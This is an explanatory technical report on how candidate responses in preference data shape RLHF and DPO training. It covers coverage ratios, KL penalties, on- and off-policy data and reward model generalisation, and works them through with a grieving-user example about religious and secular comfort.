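# Where the responses in preference data come from: candidates from several models, base models and human writers

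## How preference data is made and where the candidate responses enter

Each entry in preference data contains a prompt (the question or instruction given to a language model), two or more responses, and a rater's choice among them. Developers use this data to shape how a model answers once it can produce fluent text. The methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the name fits only loosely. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that some versions involve no humans and some involve no reinforcement learning, but all of them learn from preferences.

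A rater can choose only among the responses shown, so whoever decides which models or people write those responses, and with what settings, partly determines the outcome before any rating begins. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), and others a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time").

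### From a prompt to a recorded choice

Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then runs on into scraps of web text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. The first part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on good examples of questions with answers. Some papers, including *Tulu 3* (2024), also call the resulting model a "base model" because preference training builds on it. In this report, the term means only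 the model before supervised fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that picks actions with certain probabilities. A language model is a policy whose actions are responses. For a prompt x, it gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. So the model has a great many possible replies to "I'm struggling with a loss", some far more probable than others.

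When a developer samples a response from a model, a setting called temperature changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "time" a probability of 0.8 and "God" 0.2 after "Take comfort in". A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33.

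The developer then collects candidate responses, the texts that a rater will compare. The candidates that one rater sees together for one prompt form a candidate set, which usually has at most four members, according to Zhang and colleagues. The candidate pool is all the models, people and settings that supply candidates. In the simplest arrangement, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the supervised fine-tuned model writes both candidates. Many datasets use responses from several models instead. The Tülu 3 recipe, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes it, starts from 271,000 prompts and collects responses from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o scores them, and the recipe pairs the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. The model trained on these pairs has 8 billion parameters,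 so it learns mostly from text that much larger models wrote. Ivison and colleagues also include candidates from human writers and from public web comments, where votes replace a rater's choice.

In the usual interfaces, which Lambert describes, the rater then marks a position on a scale between response A and response B. A five-point scale allows a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which forces a choice, and gave raters a place for notes. Reward-model training uses only which response won, not the position on the scale. The dataset stores each comparison as a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of prompt, winner and loser.

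The rater can be a model instead of a person. Lambert dates the rise of model judges to the GPT-4 generation, the first that could score texts consistently enough. Price has also encouraged their use. GPT-4o's scores for the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000, whereas Lambert puts a smallish contract for human preference data at about $500,000, though the two sums do not buy the same amount of data. Research papers also tend to use model judges. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a ranking model called PairRM in place of costly human raters, and *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Findings based on model judges reflect those models' preferences, and apply to human raters only as far as the two agree.

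### From choices to scores

Raters are inconsistent, and a dataset of their choices needs a model of how a choice comes about. Nearly all work in this field uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r, and the chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}$$

If a secular reply to the grieving user scores 2 and a curt one scores 1, the secular reply wins exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The formula can also be written as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

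*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out one explanation of the formula. In it, each rater attaches a fixed hidden value to each response, random noise shifts these values when the rater chooses, and the rater picks the response with the highest resulting value. The formula holds exactly only if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a roughly bell-shaped curve.

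A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number as a score. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all triples of a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the winner scores one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores one point below.

Pooling the choices of different people at this stage loses information about how they disagree. Suppose half the raters are believers who score the religious reply two points above the secular one, and the other half score it two points below. Each believer picks the religious reply 88% of the time and each of the others picks it 12% of the time, so the pooled rate is 50%. The best-fitting reward model gives the two replies equal scores, although none of the raters is indifferent. A developer can fix that by fitting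 one reward model per community, provided that the raters compared a religious reply with a secular one.

### From scores to a changed policy

The last step changes the model. The usual aim is to raise the average score of its responses without letting it wander far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

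θ stands for the model's parameters and π_θ for the policy they define. 𝔼 means an average, first over prompts x from a collection 𝒟 and then over responses y that the policy produces. The score r(x, y) comes from the reward model. π_ref is the reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Preference training starts from π_ref, and the penalty keeps π_θ close to it. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π_θ gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely produces. β sets the strength of the penalty.

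This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the reference policy gives the grieving user secular comfort 95% of the time and religious comfort 5%, and a reward model fitted to a religious community scores the religious reply one point higher. The share of religious replies rises to about 13% with β at 1, 28% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. If the reference policy had given religious comfort a probability of exactly zero, the share would stay at zero for every β.

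The 99.9% case is close to mode collapse, in which tuning narrows a model's outputs to a few typical responses. Rafailov and colleagues write that one purpose of the penalty is to prevent mode collapse, and another is to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate. Judging by these numbers, a weak penalty does little to achieve either. A narrowed model is also a poor source of candidates for the next round, because its responses resemble one another.

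Developers have two main ways to pursue this objective. In the first, which uses an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them. No human sees these responses (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*). The original candidates influence the policy only through their effect on the reward model.

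The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the exact solution around, so that the score becomes β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term in Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the unknown Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

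$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is now over the triples in the preference data, and the other symbols keep their meanings. Each fraction is a response's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability at the start. Before the first step, both fractions equal one and the bracket inside σ is zero, so the policy in effect gives each response a 50% chance of winning. Training then raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. With β at 0.1, a predicted win rate of 73% requires the winner's probability to grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the loser's.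 Over a 200-token response, this amounts to roughly 5% more probability per token.

DPO trains the model on the candidate responses themselves. It does not directly raise or lower the probability of a response that appears in no pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves this in an idealised setting.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Much of the dispute about candidate responses is over whether the model being trained should write them, but papers define "on-policy", "off-policy" and "offline" differently. Suppose a supervised fine-tuned model writes a batch of responses before preference training begins. Li and Khashabi call the batch on-policy, as does *Tulu 3*, although its "strictly on-policy" mix pairs each such response with one from another model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, call the batch off-policy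 and use "offline" for responses from people or stronger models. Tajwar and colleagues reserve "on-policy" for new responses sampled from the current snapshot of the policy, and count DPO on a fixed dataset as offline even though its pairs typically come from the reference policy. Sun and colleagues classify responses by whether they are generated during the training loop.

*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if the reference policy gives it a probability above some small constant, whoever wrote it. This makes some sense, since the mathematics depends on the probability and not the author. The definition is awkward to apply, though, because even a response the model wrote can have a tiny probability. If each token in a 200-token response had a probability of one half, the whole response would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

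From here on, *on-policy data* means candidate responses sampled from the model being trained, in its current or very recent state. *Off-policy data* means candidate responses from any other source, such as other models, human writers or a fixed older dataset. Responses from the starting model are on-policy when training begins and become off-policy as the model changes, though there is no agreed threshold for how much change is too much. Some developers train in rounds to keep the data current. Matrenok and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers ran DPO several times with β at 0.1, each time updating the reference policy and sampling new responses from it.

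### Four secular replies

In the example of the grieving user, suppose a single tuned model supplies all the candidates. A religious rater sees four replies, which recommend patience, talking with friends, seeing a grief counsellor, and taking a walk and resting. She would have liked one to mention prayer, but none does. She picks the warmest, and the dataset gains a triple in which a warm secular reply is preferred to a brisk one.

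A rater with no religion who likes warmth would have produced the same triple, so the data doesn't distinguish the two raters. The reward model learns to score warmth highly. No comparison includes a religious reply, so the model could score one at −5 or +5 and fit the data equally well. DPO raises the probability of the warm secular reply, but the data has no religious reply whose probability it could raise. Hiring more religious raters wouldn't help, because they would choose among the same kinds of reply. A rater could add the comment "I wish it had mentioned God", but neither loss uses comments.

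The model that wrote the four replies may well be able to write a religious one. Zhang and colleagues argue that models know of such values but express others by default, which makes this a sampling problem. If a model offers religious comfort in 1% of its replies, about 4% of sets of four independently sampled replies will give a believer at least one such reply to choose.

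## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about responses nobody was shown

The believer who saw four secular replies left no record that she wanted a mention of prayer. To see how much a choice does record, suppose that replies differ only in how much religious content they have, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a full prayer). Each rater has an ideal point on the scale and prefers the reply nearer to it. A rater who sees candidates at 2 and 6 picks 2 if her ideal is below 4, the midpoint, and 6 if it is above. Her choice shows only which side of 4 her ideal is on, since raters with ideals of 5 and 10 would both pick 6.

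Now suppose that all the candidates lie between 1 and 3. Every midpoint then lies in that range, so a rater whose ideal is 4 and a rater whose ideal is 9 both pick the higher candidate in every pair. Their choices are identical however many pairs they see. Pairing a candidate at 9 with one at 3 separates them, because the midpoint is 6 and the first rater picks the candidate at 3 while the second picks the one at 9.

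A rater's choices can locate her ideal response even if nobody has shown it to her. Suppose responses are placed on a numbered scale and she prefers whichever is nearer her ideal. If she picks 6 over 10, her ideal is below 8, and if she picks 10 over 4, it is above 7, so it must lie between 7 and 8. This inference would be wrong about someone who likes either a plain secular reply or a full prayer but finds anything in between insincere, because he has no single ideal point.

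Real raters are also inconsistent, which can help locate their ideals. Suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and a response's score falls by a tenth of its squared distance from the rater's ideal. A rater whose ideal is 4 then picks a candidate at 3 over one at 1 in 69% of choices, and a rater whose ideal is 9 does so in 94%. Enough choices would separate the two raters even though both candidates are below both ideals. But if the score falls by one point per unit of distance, both raters pick the higher candidate in 88% of choices, because it is two units nearer to either ideal. What we can learn from a narrow set of candidates therefore depends on how scores behave outside their range, which nobody has observed.

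Replies differ in many respects, such as warmth, length and religious content, so a person's ideal reply is a point in a space of many dimensions. A choice between two candidates shows which side of the plane halfway between them the ideal lies on. If all the candidates have the same amount of religious content, these choices cannot distinguish a religious ideal from a secular one with the same warmth and length.

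### How quickly choices narrow down an ideal

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, worked out how quickly choices of this kind narrow down an unknown point. In their simplest case, the candidates are random draws from a bell curve whose centre is unknown, and the rater always prefers the draw nearer the centre. Each choice therefore shows which side of the pair's average the centre is on. After n pairs, the centre must lie between the closest average below it and the closest above, and this interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Averaging the draws and ignoring the choices gives an error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If the standard deviation is 1, the interval is about 0.035 wide after 100 pairs and about 0.00035 wide after 10,000, while the typical error of the plain average falls from 0.07 to 0.007.

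The fast rate requires midpoints close to the true value. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) describes each preference as showing which side of a random midpoint the unknown value is on, and attributes the 1/n rate in its example to the positive density of midpoints around that value. In both papers, one unknown value determines both where the candidates fall and what the rater likes, so some midpoints always land near it. Preference data does not guarantee this, because a model's habits determine the candidates while the rater's taste determines the choices. For example, if all candidates lie between 1 and 3 and the rater's ideal is 9, a million pairs still leave every ideal from 3 to 10 possible.

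The 2026 paper also describes a case where comparisons reveal nothing even though the candidates come from the right source. In an exponential distribution, smaller values are more probable whatever the parameter is, so a rater who prefers the more probable of two values always picks the smaller one. If she instead labels each value as good or bad, according to whether its probability passes a fixed threshold, her labels do locate the parameter. In other cases, every value passes the threshold, so the labels are useless, but comparisons may still be informative. For preference data, this suggests that a rater who could mark all four secular replies as poor would tell the developer something that her choice among them doesn't.

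Both papers get the fast rate by assuming that raters never err. When choices are noisy, the error shrinks at the ordinary 1/√n rate. Jourdan and colleagues add that a choice between two candidates of similar quality is nearly random.

### The coverage ratio

Theorists measure the gap between the candidates and the responses that matter with a ratio. Let μ(y | x) be the sampling distribution, meaning the probability that the source of the candidates produces response y to prompt x. The coverage ratio is

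$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the trained policy. A high ratio means that the policy often gives a response that the raters seldom saw. In the example of the grieving user, the reference policy offered religious comfort 5% of the time, and training with β at 0.5 raised this to 28%. If the reference policy wrote the candidates, the ratio for religious comfort is 0.28 / 0.05, or 5.6. If the candidates came from a model that offers religious comfort 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 280. If they came from a model that never does, it is infinite.

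The ratio limits how much the average error can grow between training and use. Suppose a reward model is wrong by 10 points about religious replies and right about everything else. If religious replies make up 0.1% of the candidates, the average squared error is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which looks small. The trained policy gives religious replies 28% of the time, so the average squared error over its own responses is 28, which is 280 times larger.

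The theorems apply the ratio to single responses, where it is harder to interpret. If a policy gives every token of a 200-token response 5% more probability than the sampling distribution does, the ratio for that response is about 17,000. The ratio for a kind of response is probably more useful, and a developer can estimate it by sampling from both distributions.

How many policies need a low ratio depends on the training method. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the ratio stays below some limit for every policy that training could produce, from single-policy coverage, where it stays below the limit for one policy of interest. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), the policy of interest is the one that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. That policy depends on the strength of the penalty, so the coverage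 a developer needs does too.

### Why DPO needs wider coverage than a reward model

Reinforcement learning with a reward model often does better than DPO on the same preference data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain this by coverage, which they measure with the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) because the reference policy writes the candidates in their proofs. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, a limit C on this ratio that holds for every policy and every response. One possible policy always gives the rarest response, so C must be at least one divided by the smallest probability the reference policy gives any response. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage, a limit that holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

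Song and colleagues show that if both methods learn scores with an average squared error of ε over the candidates, each resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. The bound uses the global C for DPO and the local C for reinforcement learning. The local C is never larger and can be much smaller.

The difference comes from how each method represents scores. A reward model outputs a number, which developers usually clip or normalise. If every score is between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. DPO's implied score is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Nothing bounds this score, and the loss depends only on its values for responses in the data.

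A case with three responses, A, B and C, shows what can go wrong. The reference policy gives A and B 50% each and never gives C, so no rater sees C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. DPO's loss depends only on A's probability relative to B's, so it is just as low for a policy with 54% A, 36% B and 10% C, or one with 6% A, 4% B and 90% C. Both of these policies have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, which never gives C. Song and colleagues base their proof on a policy like the first, in which the implied scores of A and B are slightly too low and the leftover probability goes to C. A reward model could also give C far too high a score, but if the score is finite, the best policy still never gives C, because it multiplies exp(r/β) by a reference probability of zero.

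It is less clear how much this separation matters in practice, for three reasons. First, language models give almost every response some probability, so the ratio is very large rather than infinite. Second, local coverage can also be poor, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. A policy within a KL divergence of 1 may give a response 10% of the time although the reference policy gives it about 22,000 times less often. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which reuses the local condition, also warns that a KL limit does not by itself bound the ratio. Third, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). With scores of at most 5, the limit 2R′/β is then between 100 and 1,000, so the neighbourhood is not small.

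It is also unclear whether DPO would produce the 90% policy in the counterexample. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a policy can fit the data without being one that DPO would produce. DPO starts from the reference policy, and the 90% policy is far from it.

### What training does to responses outside the data

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give some support to that doubt. They prove that a policy can minimise the DPO loss whatever probabilities it gives to responses outside the data, provided that its probabilities for responses in the data are in the right proportions. But like Pan and colleagues, they prove that in an idealised setting training leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged. A response in the data becomes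 more probable if it wins more often than the current policy predicts, and less probable if it wins less often.

In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so training on some responses changes the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues took one step of DPO on a single pair, the winner became more probable and the loser less, as the theorem predicts. A response with nearly the same meaning as the winner also became noticeably more probable, although it was not in the data. With a large dataset, these side effects accumulated, and many winners became less probable after training.

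Such spillover can be useful. In an example from Song and colleagues, restated here on the line from 0 to 10, a model gives responses at 0, 5 and 10 with equal probability, and training can only tilt it towards one end. The data compares 0 with 5, and raters prefer 5. A moderate upward tilt changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data become less common, and the response at 10, which nobody rated, becomes the most common. This suits a rater whose ideal is 10, but a rater whose ideal is 5 would have made the same choices, and she dislikes 10 as much as 0.

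Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can make a model with limited flexibility worse even when the data covers every response. In their example, three responses have true scores of 2, 3 and 1 and start with equal probabilities. The model has one adjustable parameter, which makes the first response more probable and the second less. Most comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO turns the parameter up, and the second response, the best of the three, becomes less probable. With β at 10, the first rises from 33% to 37%, the second falls from 33% to 30%, and the average score drops from 2 to 1.97. If most comparisons had been between the second response and the others, the parameter would have moved the other way. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' proof that global coverage is enough for DPO, because they assume that its implied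 scores are accurate on the candidates, and this model cannot represent accurate scores. So how often raters compare each pair matters, as well as which responses they see.

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) as a remedy for drift. At each step, the developer computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and adds a KL penalty computed on those responses. Nobody rates the new responses and no reward model scores them, since they are used only to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

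On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, against 44.4% and 69 for DPO, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. PPO still had a higher win rate in the earlier results that Song and colleagues cite. They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data. DPO lowered the model's score on the MT-Bench chat benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for response length, the original model scored 26.0, the DPO model 28.4 and the HyPO model 30.7. The gains are modest, and models judged all of the win rates and benchmark scores.

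HyPO adds no information about what raters think of responses outside the data. If the reference policy rarely offers religious comfort and none of the candidate responses do, HyPO's penalty helps keep the trained policy close to the reference, so the model still rarely offers it.

### When another source writes the candidates

Many preference datasets contain responses from several models, so Song and colleagues' assumption that the reference policy wrote the candidates often fails. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* lists several other recent analyses that also assume it. Without the assumption, the coverage ratio splits into two factors:

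$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

The first factor measures how far training has moved the policy from the reference policy, which the KL penalty restrains. The second measures how the reference policy differs from the source of the candidates, which the penalty does not affect.

Suppose the reference policy suggests a helpline in 30% of its replies to grieving users, and the models that wrote the candidates do so in 0.1%. The coverage ratio for helpline replies is then 300 before training begins. Staying near the reference policy no longer keeps the trained policy near the data, so the guarantee for reinforcement learning with a reward model also no longer holds. The reward model has to score helpline replies by extrapolating from other kinds of replies.

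The second factor can also be smaller than one. If the candidates come from a source that offers religious comfort 25% of the time, the ratio for a policy that offers it 28% of the time is 1.1, compared with 5.6 when the reference policy wrote the candidates. The outside source therefore gives better coverage than the model's own responses. A developer can choose sources that improve coverage of the responses the trained policy is likely to give.

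Kim and colleagues analyze DPO when the data and the reference policy contain different responses. They find that training can reliably promote only good responses that are in the data and that the reference policy can also produce. They recommend including more high-quality responses in the data and training in rounds that update both the reference policy and the candidates.

They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and the UltraFeedback preference dataset. In the first round, they replaced the preferred responses with ones that the reference policy wrote and a reward model picked as best. In the second, the first-round model wrote the replacements. The first-round model beat plain DPO on the original data 52.7% of the time, the second-round model beat the first-round model 52.1% of the time, and the second-round model beat plain DPO 58.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry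 formula, the first two results imply that the second-round model would beat plain DPO only about 55% of the time, so some of these figures are probably fairly noisy. The experiment changed both the quality of the preferred responses and who wrote them, so it can't show which change helped.

Kim and colleagues also studied a simplified model in which responses are numbers and the sampler keeps the best of K responses as one member of each pair. This gives a stronger training signal when the policy is far from its target. Close to the target, the data determines the answer less precisely, by their measure, than it does with ordinary sampling. Training in rounds has a further benefit. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that DPO needs fewer comparisons in total when the current policy writes each new batch.

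### Responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives

The KL penalty can keep a response rare even if raters see it and like it, because the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of response one time in a million, and raters score it 5 points above the usual reply, so they would pick it 99.3% of the time in a direct comparison. With β at 1, its probability rises by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, so the optimal policy gives it about once in 6,700 replies. A developer could add thousands of such responses from another source and record every choice correctly, and the optimal policy would still almost never give one.

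*The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes a more general claim of the same kind, that later training can succeed only if the pre-trained model already gives enough probability to good responses. It makes the same claim for best-of-N, in which a developer samples N responses and keeps the best. For example, a response with a probability of one in a million takes about a million samples to find.

A weaker penalty loosens this limit. With β at 0.5, the same response makes up 2.2% of replies. At about 0.36 it makes up half, and at 0.1 nearly all. Developers usually choose 0.1 or less, so the reference policy restrains the trained model less than the case with β at 1 suggests. A weaker penalty also amplifies errors in the reward model. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 1.4 points lifts a one-in-a-million response to 55% of replies, and a reward model error of 1.4 points can do the same for a bad response.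 A weaker penalty therefore requires more accurate scores for rare responses and more of those responses in the candidate pool.

Training in rounds has a similar effect. If the developer makes each trained policy the next reference policy, each round multiplies a response's odds by exp(r/β) again. With β at 1, the response with the 5-point advantage goes from 0.015% of replies after one round to 2.2% after two and 77% after three. Kim and colleagues prove that repeated rounds reach the target in their simplified model, but they assume that every round's candidates can include any response. Here the first round is the obstacle, because 100,000 candidates from the reference policy have only about a one in ten chance of including that response at all, so it has to come from another source.

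### When most raters prefer something else

Finally, suppose that the candidate pool has plenty of religious and secular replies, the reference policy gives each half the time, and 80% of raters prefer the secular one. One might hope for a model that gives secular replies about 80% of the time. Slocum and colleagues show that KL-penalised training has a very different optimum. When a share p of raters prefers a response, its probability under the optimal policy is proportional to

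$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, this raises each share to the tenth power. The secular reply's 4 to 1 advantage among raters becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the model gives it 99.9999% of the time. Even if only 55% of raters prefer the secular reply, the model gives it 88% of the time. Good coverage is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a model to serve both groups.

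Raising β to 1 would remove the exponent but also restore the full influence of the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues trace this dilemma to the two parts of the KL penalty, an entropy term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and a cross-entropy term that penalises responses improbable under the reference policy. In ordinary training, β sets the strength of both. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own strength α, so the optimal policy becomes proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

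The table shows what each setting does if the reference policy gives secular replies 95% of the time and 80% of raters prefer them.

| Training objective | Share of secular replies |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 98.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | more than 99.9999% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 84% |

An α of 1 comes close to the raters' shares, but it also flattens the reference policy's probabilities over all responses, including bad ones. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of α and was best at intermediate ones. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with their method, Soft Preference Learning, and plotted the variety of the responses against their quality. Across nine combinations of measures, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. It beat all the other sampling methods they tried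 on six of the nine.

Models also attempted mathematics problems up to 128 times each. On the hardest grade-school problems, those trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than those trained with DPO, apparently because their attempts were more varied. The DPO models did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works.

Overweighting the majority can correct errors, such as when one rater has misread a reply. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree in 37% of cases in the dataset they used to train their chat models, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. But when raters disagree about religion, favouring the majority removes a reply that some users want. A pooled win rate of 80% could come from either kind of disagreement.

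## How reward models judge responses unlike those they were trained on

A reward model might still generalize from the responses raters saw to a kind they seldom saw. The reward model for the grieving user began as a language model, and its pre-training text surely included prayers and letters of condolence. After learning from secular replies that raters like warmth, it might score a warm prayer highly, although no rater ever compared one. The coverage ratio doesn't account for this, because it depends only on how often the candidates include a kind of response.

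Researchers test reward models on comparisons that differ from their training data. They usually report accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%.

### New prompts and new responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish prompt shift from response shift. A reward model trained on questions about cooking and used on questions about law faces prompt shift. In response shift, the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source, such as another model or a later version of the same one. For example, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems, Llama models tend to write a few structured steps while Qwen models write longer answers. The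 choice of candidates affects only response shift.

Unfamiliar responses also seem to hurt reward models more than unfamiliar prompts do. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model for summaries on English data and on machine translations of it into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the original data, 70.3% with only the prompts translated and 65.7% with only the summaries translated. The reward model was also overconfident. On average, the win probabilities implied by its scores differed from its actual accuracy by 14.5 percentage points for the English pairs and 20 for the pairs with translated summaries.

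LeVine and colleagues then changed random words in the summaries. A few changes lowered the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, while many changes lowered both. The reward model was therefore most overconfident about text that was only slightly odd. Another model's responses are probably closer to that kind of text than to gibberish. The researchers do not claim that random word changes represent any real shift, and they tested only one reward model on one dataset.

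They also tried to detect unfamiliar responses from the reward model's scores alone. Given one pair with translated summaries and one ordinary pair, their detector rated the translated pair as less familiar 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The result may be weak because the training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so nothing makes their overall level track familiarity.

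### Explicit and implicit reward models

A DPO-trained policy implies a score for each response, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which researchers call an implicit reward model. They call a language model with a scoring layer an explicit reward model. A developer can use either to judge new candidates in later rounds of training.

An early comparison by Lin and colleagues used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one preference dataset and tested it on held-out data from that dataset and on five others. The explicit reward models were more accurate than the implicit ones in 52% of the tests on the same dataset and in over 90% of the tests on other datasets. There, the implicit models were less accurate by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

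Both kinds lost much more than that on new data. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit version fell from 77.5% to 65.6% and the implicit one from 74.8% to 62.0%. Prompts, responses and raters all changed at once in these tests, so the change in responses may account for only part of the loss.

A smaller test isolated response shift by having two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses to UltraFeedback's test prompts, which GPT-4 judged as it had judged the original data. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one on the responses of both versions. Lin and colleagues also used the two kinds of reward model to pick winners and losers for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the model trained with explicit scores won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and the one trained with implicit scores won 11.1%, up from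 10.1% before the first round.

One explanation for the gap was that implicit reward models have a harder task, since they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Recognising a correct cycle is much easier than finding one. Their implicit reward models told correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit reward models, even though the implicit models could not generate a single correct cycle.

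### Why rewording can reverse a score

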